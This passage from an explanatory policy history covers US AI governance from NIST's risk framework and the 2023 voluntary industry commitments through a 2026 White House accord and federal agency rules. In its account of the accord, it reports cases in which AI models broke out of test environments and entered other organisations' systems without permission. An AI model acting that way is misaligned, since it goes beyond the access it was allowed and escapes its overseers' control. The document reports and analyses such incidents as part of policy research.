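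One sentence in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) is nearly identical to one of the institute's. In it, NIST called for attention to "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems" and to the alignment of "ever more powerful advanced AI systems". The sentence before it also uses the institute's words, describing effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". NIST replaced the institute's reference to "existential" risks with "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society". NIST did not credit the institute, but it said that the paper incorporated responses to its request for information, and such a long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. UC Berkeley (2021) researchers had also raised the subject in their response, which named global catastrophes as one of three categories of risk.

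NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the initial draft of March 2022, omits the sentence from its rewritten overview. NIST did add a related idea, that some risks are unacceptable and raise the question of whether to build the system at all. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) responded by asking for more emphasis on catastrophic risks and a new principle on alignment with human values. NIST did not adopt such a principle, and version 1.0 does not discuss alignment in this sense.

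NIST restored the mention of catastrophic risk in the second draft, in August 2022, and kept it in section 1.2.3 of the final framework. The framework says that an organisation should safely stop building and using a system whose risks are unacceptable, such as when serious harm is about to happen, "severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present", "until risks can be sufficiently managed". The word "catastrophic" appears nowhere else in the framework.

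The clause applies to both agendas. Under it, a hospital should stop using a triage tool that is already sending dying patients to the waiting room, and a laboratory should stop developing a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

### What the Berkeley researchers proposed

Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, all at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most detailed proposals on catastrophic risk in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022). Hendrycks also co-founded the Center for AI Safety that year. The four assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write in-depth guidance on catastrophes, so they drafted text that it could insert. They kept the pieces small and separable so that NIST could reject one without losing the others, and they tried to avoid imposing unreasonable costs on developers.

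The researchers wanted organisations to look for misuses as well as intended uses, include catastrophic risks in their assessments, address human rights harms, and report what they found. At each stage of development, a team would list the ways an attacker or an ordinary user could misuse its system. To rate possible harm, they adapted a scale from NIST's existing guidance on information security and added factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society. They also recommended a later supplement for general-purpose AI.

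Barrett and his co-authors, with Mark Nitzberg, then commented on the second draft in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). The table compares version 1.0 with the main requests in the paper and the letter.

| Request | What NIST did in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Keep the clause on ceasing development | Kept it, with some new wording |
| Ask organisations to identify other beneficial uses of a system | Added "potentially beneficial uses" to the map function |
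| Make misuse an explicit part of identifying impacts | Did not add it there, but added "abuse or misuse" to the passage on security |
| Plan responses to all identified risks | Asked for responses only to high-priority risks |
| Make clear that safety testing comes before deployment | Changed the wording to refer to a system "to be deployed" |
| Add a scale for rating catastrophic harm to society | Included no such scale |
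| Write a supplement for general-purpose AI | Left this for later |

Some of the small changes probably came from the letter. For instance, the researchers suggested a new sentence about tracking emergent risks, and NIST used it word for word. The clause on ceasing development, however, was already in the draft when they wrote the letter, and they only asked NIST to keep it. They had commented three times before, so they may have helped inspire the clause, but the letter is not evidence that they did.

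NIST adopted little of the larger proposals. In their revised version of February 2023, Barrett and colleagues observed that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. That is a fair description of version 1.0, in which NIST gave organisations a reason to stop but very little help in deciding when.

### Testing the clause

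If a developer's tests suggested that its new language model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the clause would be highly relevant. Because it covers development as well as release, the developer might have to interrupt a training run, and could lose a great deal of money and its lead over competitors.

The developer decides whether to stop, without having to notify any outside body or get its agreement. The AI Risk Management Framework refers to the risks that "the organization determines to be highest", and recommends independent assessors only as one option for testing.

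NIST also did not explain how a developer can tell when a catastrophic risk is "present". It defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of a pandemic is a risk of catastrophe. The clause might forbid most advanced models if any such chance counts, or not apply until it is too late if the catastrophe must be likely. The developer has to choose a threshold somewhere in between.

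NIST already had a partial measure of severity. UC Berkeley researchers pointed out that its information security guidance included criteria for a "catastrophic adverse effect", but NIST did not refer to them in the clause. Even a good severity scale would not have solved the problem of estimating probability. The Federation of American Scientists had told NIST that existing methods for measuring AI risks were inadequate, partly because the behaviour of many systems is hard to predict. In the final text, NIST similarly conceded that a risk management framework may not yet be usable in some contexts because nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable.

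NIST's late edits did not make the clause easier to apply. The second draft referred to "some cases" in which a system presents "the highest risk". NIST dropped "some", which makes the instruction firmer, but replaced "the highest risk" with "unacceptable" levels of risk, which depend on a tolerance that each organisation sets. Work could originally resume once the organisation had "mitigated" the risks, and NIST changed this to "managed". Since the framework counts accepting a risk as a way of managing it, a developer could argue that formally accepting the risk was enough. That reading would defeat the purpose of the clause, but the only wording against it is the word "sufficiently".

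A developer that ignores the clause faces no penalty from NIST, but there might be indirect consequences. Barrett and colleagues argued that courts and insurers may come to expect companies to use the framework as part of due care, as can happen with NIST's cybersecurity framework. A company that publicly claimed to follow the AI RMF and did not might also face a deception case from the FTC. Both remedies work best after something has gone wrong, so they are much better suited to the harm from a faulty triage tool than to a pandemic.

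### The generative AI profile

NIST designed the framework so that it could add profiles, which apply the four functions to a particular setting or technology. In Executive Order 14110, Biden asked for a profile on generative AI. NIST described the profile in its draft as a companion to the AI RMF and published the final version in July 2024.

The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. They include confidently stated falsehoods, harmful bias, privacy violations, abusive images, and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST suggested more than 200 actions to address these risks, making the profile far more specific than the original framework. NIST also told organisations to plan for halting development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk, which at least makes the clause in section 1.2.3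 something a company can prepare for.

The profile resembles the supplement that Barrett and his co-authors had recommended, but NIST wrote it because the president ordered it to. It also left out much of what concerned them. NIST limited the profile to risks with some empirical evidence, which included weapons information, and excluded speculative risks that might arise from more advanced systems, such as loss of human control.

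### The AI Safety Institute and its successor

In November 2023, days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. The institute gave NIST a more direct role in addressing catastrophic risk, because it set out to test advanced models itself, whereas the AI RMF was written for organisations to assess themselves. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It also drafted guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of foundation models, including for weapons.

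The institute had no power to demand access or block a release, so it depended on the companies' cooperation. Its existence also depended on the administration, because Congress had not created it by statute.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and said that regulation in the name of national security had held back innovators. Much of the institute's work continued under the new name. Lutnick told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign AI systems as well as American ones. That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than leading American models.

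NIST has continued to emphasise testing. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against machine learning systems, including AI agents, and ways to limit those attacks. NIST used the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" for these systems, by then the Trump administration's term for AI.

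### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF. According to a notice now on NIST's online excerpt *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency must remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Version 1.0 contains less of this material than the instruction implies. The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in it, though NIST did ask organisations to assess the environmental impact of training AI models and to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. The generative AI profile covers misinformation much more extensively.

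A narrow revision could therefore leave most of the framework intact, including fairness as one of the seven characteristics, but NIST could also rewrite much more. The instruction does not mention the clause on ceasing development, which is still in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the online version of the chapter on risk. In 2026 the agency's website still offered version 1.0, with a notice that a revision was in progress.

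The revision could affect state law too. Under Colorado's AI Act as signed in 2024, a company that found and corrected its own violation could defend itself partly by showing that it complied with the latest version of the AI RMF. Texas passed a law in 2025 with a similar defence based on the latest generative AI profile. NIST can therefore change what a company must do to use these defences by revising its voluntary guidance, without a vote in either state's legislature.

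### Whether companies use the framework

Most of the public evidence that companies use the framework comes from the companies themselves. When NIST released version 1.0, it published statements from organisations that had committed to use or promote the framework, so some may have committed only to promoting it. Microsoft went further in July 2023 and promised to implement it broadly across the company. The state laws give other companies a reason to implement it too.

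These statements do not show how much any company changed. Because NIST lets organisations choose among the 72 subcategories, a company that keeps an inventory of its AI systems and one that pays for independent testing can both truthfully claim to use the framework. NIST also warned in its March 2022 draft against using the framework to certify AI systems, so customers have no official certificate to ask for.

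Even full adoption would not prove that the framework reduces harm. Tabassi wrote in 2023 that NIST would work with others on ways to measure the framework's effectiveness, including whether it made AI systems more trustworthy. She expected a formal review by 2028, with input from the framework's users.

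## The voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 4 May 2023, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of four AI companies at the White House: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and Congress was not close to passing a law on such models. The White House later described the meeting as a chance to stress the companies' responsibility for safe innovation. Officials also asked the executives to come back with proposals for what they would do. This suited the office of Deputy Chief of Staff Bruce Reed, which wanted quick results on AI.

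The companies therefore helped write their own promises, several of which resemble what the more careful companies were already doing. OpenAI, for instance, had more than 50 outside experts look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The administration also heard from others. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, and the administration consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, less than three weeks before the announcement.

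On 21 July 2023 Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. He said the companies had a "fundamental obligation" to ensure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September. Apple followed in July 2024, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

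### The eight promises

The White House grouped the commitments under safety, security and trust, not by agenda, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on their wording.

| Group | What the companies promised | Agenda served |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Have insiders and outsiders red-team their models | Both |
| Safety | 2. Share information with companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | Mainly catastrophic risk |
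| Security | 3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders | Catastrophic risk |
| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | Both |
| Trust | 5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | Present harm |
| Trust | 6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them | Both |
| Trust | 7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy | Mainly present harm |
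| Trust | 8. Build advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change | Neither |

The promise on model weights is among the most specific. Companies said they would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights securely. Stolen weights could help someone make a weapon, so the promise serves the catastrophic-risk agenda. It was also easy to make, because companies already had reason to protect weights as valuable trade secrets. The promise covers only unreleased weights, so Meta, which had published the weights of Llama 2 three days before the announcement, could go on publishing others.

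The promise on AI-generated content covers sound and images but not text, so it doesn't address phishing emails or fake reviews. Companies agreed to develop watermarks (hidden signals in the content) or provenance data (a record of where it came from), and to apply them to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed". They set no deadline for developing it, so a company could work on one indefinitely and keep releasing image generators without marks.

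None of the eight promises would have helped a tenant rejected because of an algorithmic score. The companies mentioned bias and discrimination under red-teaming, public reports and research, but as problems to look for in their own models. They did not promise to tell people when a model had contributed to a decision about them, or to provide a person who could correct the decision, as OSTP had recommended in the Blueprint. Some of these omissions were unavoidable, since developers such as OpenAI do not choose tenants themselves. But the companies could have promised to require these protections from customers who used their models to choose tenants or employees.

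### Red-teaming as the shared tool

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or do harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and security firms later borrowed it for simulated break-ins.

A developer chooses a harm to look for and recruits testers who know about it. The testers try to produce the harm through direct requests, disguised requests and long conversations that approach the subject gradually. They record what worked, the developer changes the model or adds a filter, and the testers try again.

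To test for weapons risks, biologists might ask the model to help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. A good test would also measure how much progress a similar novice could make without the model. To test for discrimination, testers might give the model the same résumé under different names and compare its advice.

The two tests need different kinds of evidence. One complete and accurate answer about a pathogen is enough to reveal a serious problem, but discrimination usually appears as a difference in rates. Suppose the model recommends an interview for 620 of 1,000 copies of a résumé under one set of names, and for 550 of 1,000 under another. No single answer looks wrong, so a tester looking for shocking outputs would miss the difference. Red-teaming can find bias only if the team also runs large comparisons of this kind.

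In the July text, published by the White House, the companies promised to give significant attention to five areas: weapons, hacking, a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, its ability to copy itself, and societal risks "such as bias and discrimination". Biden took a similarly broad approach in Executive Order 14110. He defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour and the risks of misuse. He also required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government.

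This broad definition allowed civil rights groups and biosecurity groups to both ask for more red-teaming without disagreeing in public. They would still have to compete for the testers' time, and neither the companies nor Biden decided how to divide it.

The White House had already backed public testing of AI models. On the day of the May meeting, it announced that several developers would open their models to testers at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. One aim was to see how well the models matched the principles in the Blueprint and the AI RMF. More than 2,000 people took part in the testing in August.

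The most important omission is a safety standard that models had to meet before release. The White House listed red-teaming under "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but the companies did not promise to withhold a model that failed. A company could find that its model helped novices with pathogens, publish a summary, release the model anyway, and still meet its red-teaming commitment. In the AI RMF, NIST had at least told organisations to stop when a catastrophic risk was present, though it let them decide when that was the case.

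### Which models the promises covered

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

The promises on red-teaming, model weights, rewards for outsiders, labelling and public reports mention models or systems "within scope" or "in scope". These five have the most practical content. The promises on information sharing, research and addressing society's problems are broader and do not depend on the scope clause.

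When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the promises to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own "current most advanced model". It is not clear whether this version bound the first seven companies, because they had already signed the earlier one.

Suppose a signatory releases a new model in late 2023 that only matches GPT-4. The July clause does not cover this model, whoever makes it, because the clause applies only to models that exceed the frontier. The company need not red-team the model or publish a report, even though the model could help a would-be poisoner as much as GPT-4 could. GPT-4 is also outside the scope because it was already on the market.

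Under the September clause, whether the new model is covered depends on which company releases it. If Cohere's best earlier model was weaker than GPT-4, the new one is covered. If OpenAI released the same model, it would not be, because OpenAI already had GPT-4. The September clause is much better at covering companies that are behind the leader, which often have smaller safety teams. It also makes sense because a company knows least about a model that goes beyond anything it has built before. But only one of two identical models would need testing, even though both pose the same danger to the public.

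Both clauses leave the meaning of "current" unclear. If it refers to the day of signing, the July clause covers every later model that is better than GPT-4, so it covers more models each year. If it refers to the day of a model's release, the clause covers only models that are better than all those already released, and a company could release models slightly weaker than the best one for years without having to publish a report. The July examples fit either reading.

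The phrase "overall more powerful" is also a problem. The White House named no test for comparing models, and a model that was worse than GPT-4 at most things but better at virology would probably not be covered by the clause. In Executive Order 14110, Biden instead used training compute, which has its own faults but can be measured.

For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it normally publishes with a new model. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI already had stronger models, so the release was probably consistent with its commitments under either clause, unless "current" meant current as of July 2023.

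Google had a weaker case a few weeks earlier. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable models in the world, to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental. The companies had promised reports for all "new significant model public releases within scope", but had not committed to a deadline for publishing them.

### How much of their promises companies could show they had kept

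The most thorough check of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They scored all 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024.

The researchers first split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. For example, the promise on model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, an insider threat programme, and limits on staff access. They then collected each company's own blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar material, using an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They did not use leaks or press reports. A company got 1 point if it had published enough to show that it met an indicator, and 0 otherwise. Across the 16 companies, there were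 480 scores to assign.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which all scored at least 60% and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of them had founded days after signing the commitments. Membership probably raised their scores directly, because one of the commitments was to set up or join such a forum.

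Companies did worst on weight security, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) therefore earned a total of about 8 of the 48 points available across all 16. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for the low scores, which otherwise look alarming because this promise is the most closely tied to catastrophic risk. A company with a good insider threat programme has reasons not to publish the details. Also, some of the signatories mostly did not develop models.

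Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence, and they note that only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure. That is slightly too generous to the companies, whose red-teaming commitment also included a promise to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in those reports. A score of zero for undisclosed red-teaming is therefore stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero for undisclosed security for model weights, provided the company had released a model that the commitments covered.

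Under a strict reading of either scope clause, some signatories may not have released any covered models by the end of 2024, and Apple had signed only five months earlier. A low score can therefore mean that a company broke its promises, kept them without publicly disclosing it, or had little to do under them.

The total also depends on how many indicators each promise produced. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30, so a company gains more from a detailed report than from excellent security. It could score 90% while doing nothing to protect its model weights. The promise to reward outsiders became two indicators, one for setting up bounties or prizes and one for adding AI to an existing bug bounty programme. In the original text these were alternatives, so a company could fulfil the promise by doing either.

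Even complete information about what the companies did would not show what the commitments achieved. Wang and colleagues counted actions from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before any company signed, so OpenAI could get credit for testing it did on GPT-4 before the May meeting. To estimate the commitments' effect, researchers would need to know what each company did before and after signing, and compare the change with that at similar companies that did not sign. This would be difficult because nearly all the leading companies had signed and public concern about AI was rising everywhere. Wang and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy, that each company report after six months on what it had done and what it had changed. The White House had not asked for such reports.

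### Whether the promises had any force

The commitments were easy to criticize as unenforceable. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some of them called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable.

Officials replied that the promises were temporary. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as "an important bridge to government action". The July text had also said that safety would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulations in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial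 Intelligence Companies* (2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that they provided "some measure of accountability" in the meantime.

Officials had a good argument for seeking voluntary commitments in July 2023. They could get promises within weeks, while binding rules would take much longer. The commitments also gave them a list of measures the leading companies had already accepted, which made it harder for those companies to claim later that the same measures were impossible. Three months after the commitments, Biden made part of the list mandatory.

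Congress passed no general law on advanced models while Biden was in office, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. As Wang and colleagues observed, nobody undid the voluntary commitments, so this temporary measure outlasted the more forceful order that followed it.

The companies had promised to follow the commitments until regulations replaced them, but had not specified which government's regulations. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a Californian law on frontier models in January 2026. A company could argue that either one had released it from the commitments that overlapped with it. The argument is weaker for the full set of commitments, since the Californian law, for example, mainly covers catastrophic risks and contains little about bias.

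Consumer protection law might make the commitments partly enforceable, as Kelley Drye had suggested. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and could affect their choices. This test suits some promises much better than others. A company that advertised watermarks it did not use would be vulnerable to a deception claim, since people rely on watermarks to judge what is real. If a company lied about its insider threat programme, the statement would be false and specific, but the FTC would also have to show that it could affect customers' choices. It might matter to business customers who trusted the company with confidential data.

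The FTC can also compel companies to produce internal documents, which would solve the main problem that Wang and her co-authors faced. Its penalties are weaker. For a first deception offence, it usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. It also has to find a misleading promise. The law therefore does more to encourage honesty about safety than safety itself, because a company that openly withdrew from the commitments would face much less legal risk than one that quietly ignored them.

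### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the first signatories in 2023, did not sign. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

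The companies agreed to four layers of controls, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) set out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
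2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The reference to hacking came from recent experience. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives as background four cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents during testing. The 2023 commitments were badly suited to such cases because companies had promised red-teaming for "major public releases", and these incidents happened before any release. The Accord fills a serious gap by covering training.

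The Accord also gives an outside auditor a continuing job. The red-teamers of 2023 looked for faults in a model, whereas the auditor is supposed to judge whether the company's whole system of controls works. In *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*, Nolan (2026) thought the Accord went slightly further than earlier promises, but noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to outside auditors. It is therefore as difficult to separate new conduct from old as it was in 2023.

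In other respects the companies promised less. The four layers contain nothing on bias, privacy or labelling AI-generated content, so the present-harm agenda has almost disappeared. They also do not mention protection of model weights by name. The auditors report to the board, whereas the 2023 signatories had promised to publish reports, so the public may never see the audits that are supposed to give it "confidence". Wang and colleagues had recommended the opposite a year earlier, asking for future commitments that outsiders could verify.

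The administration had already been secretive in August, when it completed a separate voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Officials would not disclose what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The Accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. These deadlines are firmer than anything in the 2023 commitments, and outsiders can easily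 check whether a company has named an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that had not yet examined anything.

Reactions largely repeated those of 2023. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed but called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This was a step back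 from the position of Biden's officials, who had said that new laws were necessary.

But the threat of enforcement may be greater than it was in 2023. The day after the signing, the FTC disclosed a broad safety investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nolan reported that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing demands that could force executives to hand over documents and testify. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines, so a company that tells him there that its controls are working may have to prove it to the FTC.

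## Civil rights and safety duties for federal agencies in Executive Order 14110

OSTP, NIST and the AI companies had produced only recommendations and promises. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal officials instructions, usually with deadlines. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages in the Federal Register.

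Biden began with eight principles:

1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The United States should promote responsible innovation, competition and collaboration.
3. AI development should support American workers.
4. AI policy should advance equity and civil rights.
5. The government should protect people who use or buy AI products.
6. The government should protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. The government should manage the risks of its own AI and hire people who understand the technology.
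8. The United States should lead other countries in developing AI responsibly.

Officials had to follow these principles only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", so the tasks that followed mattered more. Biden assigned each task to a specific official, in most cases with a deadline of between 30 and 365 days. Section 4 of the order covers safety and security, including the reporting duties for large training runs. Sections 5 to 9 cover innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Section 10 covers the government's own AI, and section 11 covers work with other countries.

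### What agencies produced

On present harms, Biden mostly asked for guidance and reports.

| Area | What Biden asked for | What agencies produced |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Guidance on tenant screening and online housing advertisements | Guidance from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), May 2024 |
| Hiring | Guidance for federal contractors on discrimination by hiring software | Guidance from the Labor Department, April 2024 |
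| Public benefits | Advice for states and localities that run benefit programmes with automated systems | A plan from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and guidance from the Agriculture Department, April 2024 |
| Criminal justice | A report on AI in policing, bail, sentencing, parole and prisons | A report from the Justice Department, December 2024 |
| Workers | Studies of job losses, principles for employers, and guidance on paying workers whom AI monitors | Reports and guidance, 2024 |
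| Patients and students | A strategy for AI in healthcare, and resources for schools | A school toolkit in October 2024 and a health strategy in January 2025 |
| Privacy | A review of the personal data that agencies buy, and guidelines on hiding individuals in shared data | Requests for public comment, and draft guidelines from NIST |
| Critical infrastructure | Risk assessments, a report on banks' cybersecurity, and safety guidelines | Reports, and voluntary guidelines from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), April 2024 |

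None of the tasks in the table led to a new binding rule for private firms. Biden could not create duties for landlords by himself, so he told HUD to explain how screening tenants with eviction records, criminal records and credit information can break existing housing law. A rejected tenant's lawyer could cite that guidance, but the tenant gained no new right to an explanation or an appeal.

Biden had even less control over consumer protection, because independent regulators handle much of it. He "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, for example, to have the firms they oversee check lending models for bias. The Federal Communications Commission, also an independent regulator, acted quickly, ruling in February 2024 that existing legal limits on robocalls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated voices.

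The order came closest to mandatory standards in critical infrastructure. Officials had 240 days after DHS published its guidelines to start making parts of them mandatory. That period ended in late December 2024, and the guidelines were still voluntary when Trump revoked the order a few weeks later.

By March 2024, agencies had confirmed that they finished every 90-day and 150-day action, according to Industrial Cyber's *White House issues policy on AI risk mitigation and benefits*. In October 2024, the White House reported that agencies had completed more than 100 actions, all on schedule. These figures come from the administration itself and count a meeting or a request for comments the same as a major set of guidelines. They are good evidence that officials took the order seriously, but they don't show much about whether fewer people suffered discrimination.

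### Section 10.1 and the OMB memorandum

Biden had much more power over software that the government itself uses. In section 10.1 he gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance for agencies, including "required minimum risk-management practices" for AI that affects people's rights or safety. He wanted OMB to draw on the Blueprint and the AI RMF, and listed six practices derived from them:

- consulting the public
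- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and reducing discrimination
- telling people about the use of AI
- monitoring systems after deployment
- giving people human consideration and a remedy when a decision goes against them

OSTP had only recommended such steps, but section 10.1 made them requirements for federal agencies.

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, carried out the instruction on 28 March 2024, the last permitted day, by issuing *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), also known as memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum gave each agency 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting AI and managing its risks. Brookings reported that at least 57 agencies had done so by July.

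OMB received 208 submissions on its draft memorandum and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). One commenter doubted that OMB could legally make an agency stop using AI. OMB replied that it had this authority under the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the 2022 Advancing American AI Act. These statutes let OMB cover the independent regulators that Biden had left out of the order. The memorandum also stayed in force for ten weeks after Trump revoked the order, until his OMB director replaced it.

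### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

OMB applied the minimum practices to two categories of AI.

AI is **rights-impacting** when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation. The decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities, or on access to critical government services. This definition closely follows the Blueprint's test of "rights, opportunities, or access".

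**Safety-impacting AI** is AI whose output could significantly affect safety, either by directly triggering an action or by serving as a principal basis for an official's decision. OMB's definition covers the safety of human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information.

"Principal basis" is hard to apply, so OMB also listed, for each category, 14 groups of uses that it presumed to qualify. An agency had to treat a listed use as covered if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, which is a much easier test to meet. The rights list includes tenant screening, hiring, asylum decisions and facial recognition by law enforcement. The safety list includes running dams and power grids, moving vehicles autonomously, and designing hazardous biological agents. A Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use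 did not meet the definition, but only after a documented risk assessment. The officer could not delegate that decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

OMB's definition of AI was narrower than the Blueprint's "automated system". It left out software that only follows rules written by people, and OMB rejected a request to add all automated decision systems. The minimum practices would therefore not apply to a hand-written formula that wrongly cut off someone's benefits, but they would apply to even a very simple statistical model that had learned from data and caused the same harm.

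### The minimum practices

For AI in either category, agencies had to:

1. assess its purpose, benefits, risks and data
2. test it in conditions close to real use
3. have someone who did not help develop it review the evidence
4. monitor its performance and its effects on rights and safety
5. have people review its risks at least once a year
6. reduce any new risks, and stop using it if they could not
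7. train the staff who operate it
8. provide extra human oversight for decisions with significant effects
9. publish a plain-language description of it

Rights-impacting AI required six more practices. Agencies had to:

1. test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, and reduce those that cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias
2. consult affected communities
3. keep monitoring for discrimination
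4. notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them
5. offer human review and a possible remedy
6. let people opt out in favour of a human

OMB softened several of these practices with phrases such as "where practicable". But the general rule was that an agency should not use the AI if the expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

### Deadlines, waivers and exclusions

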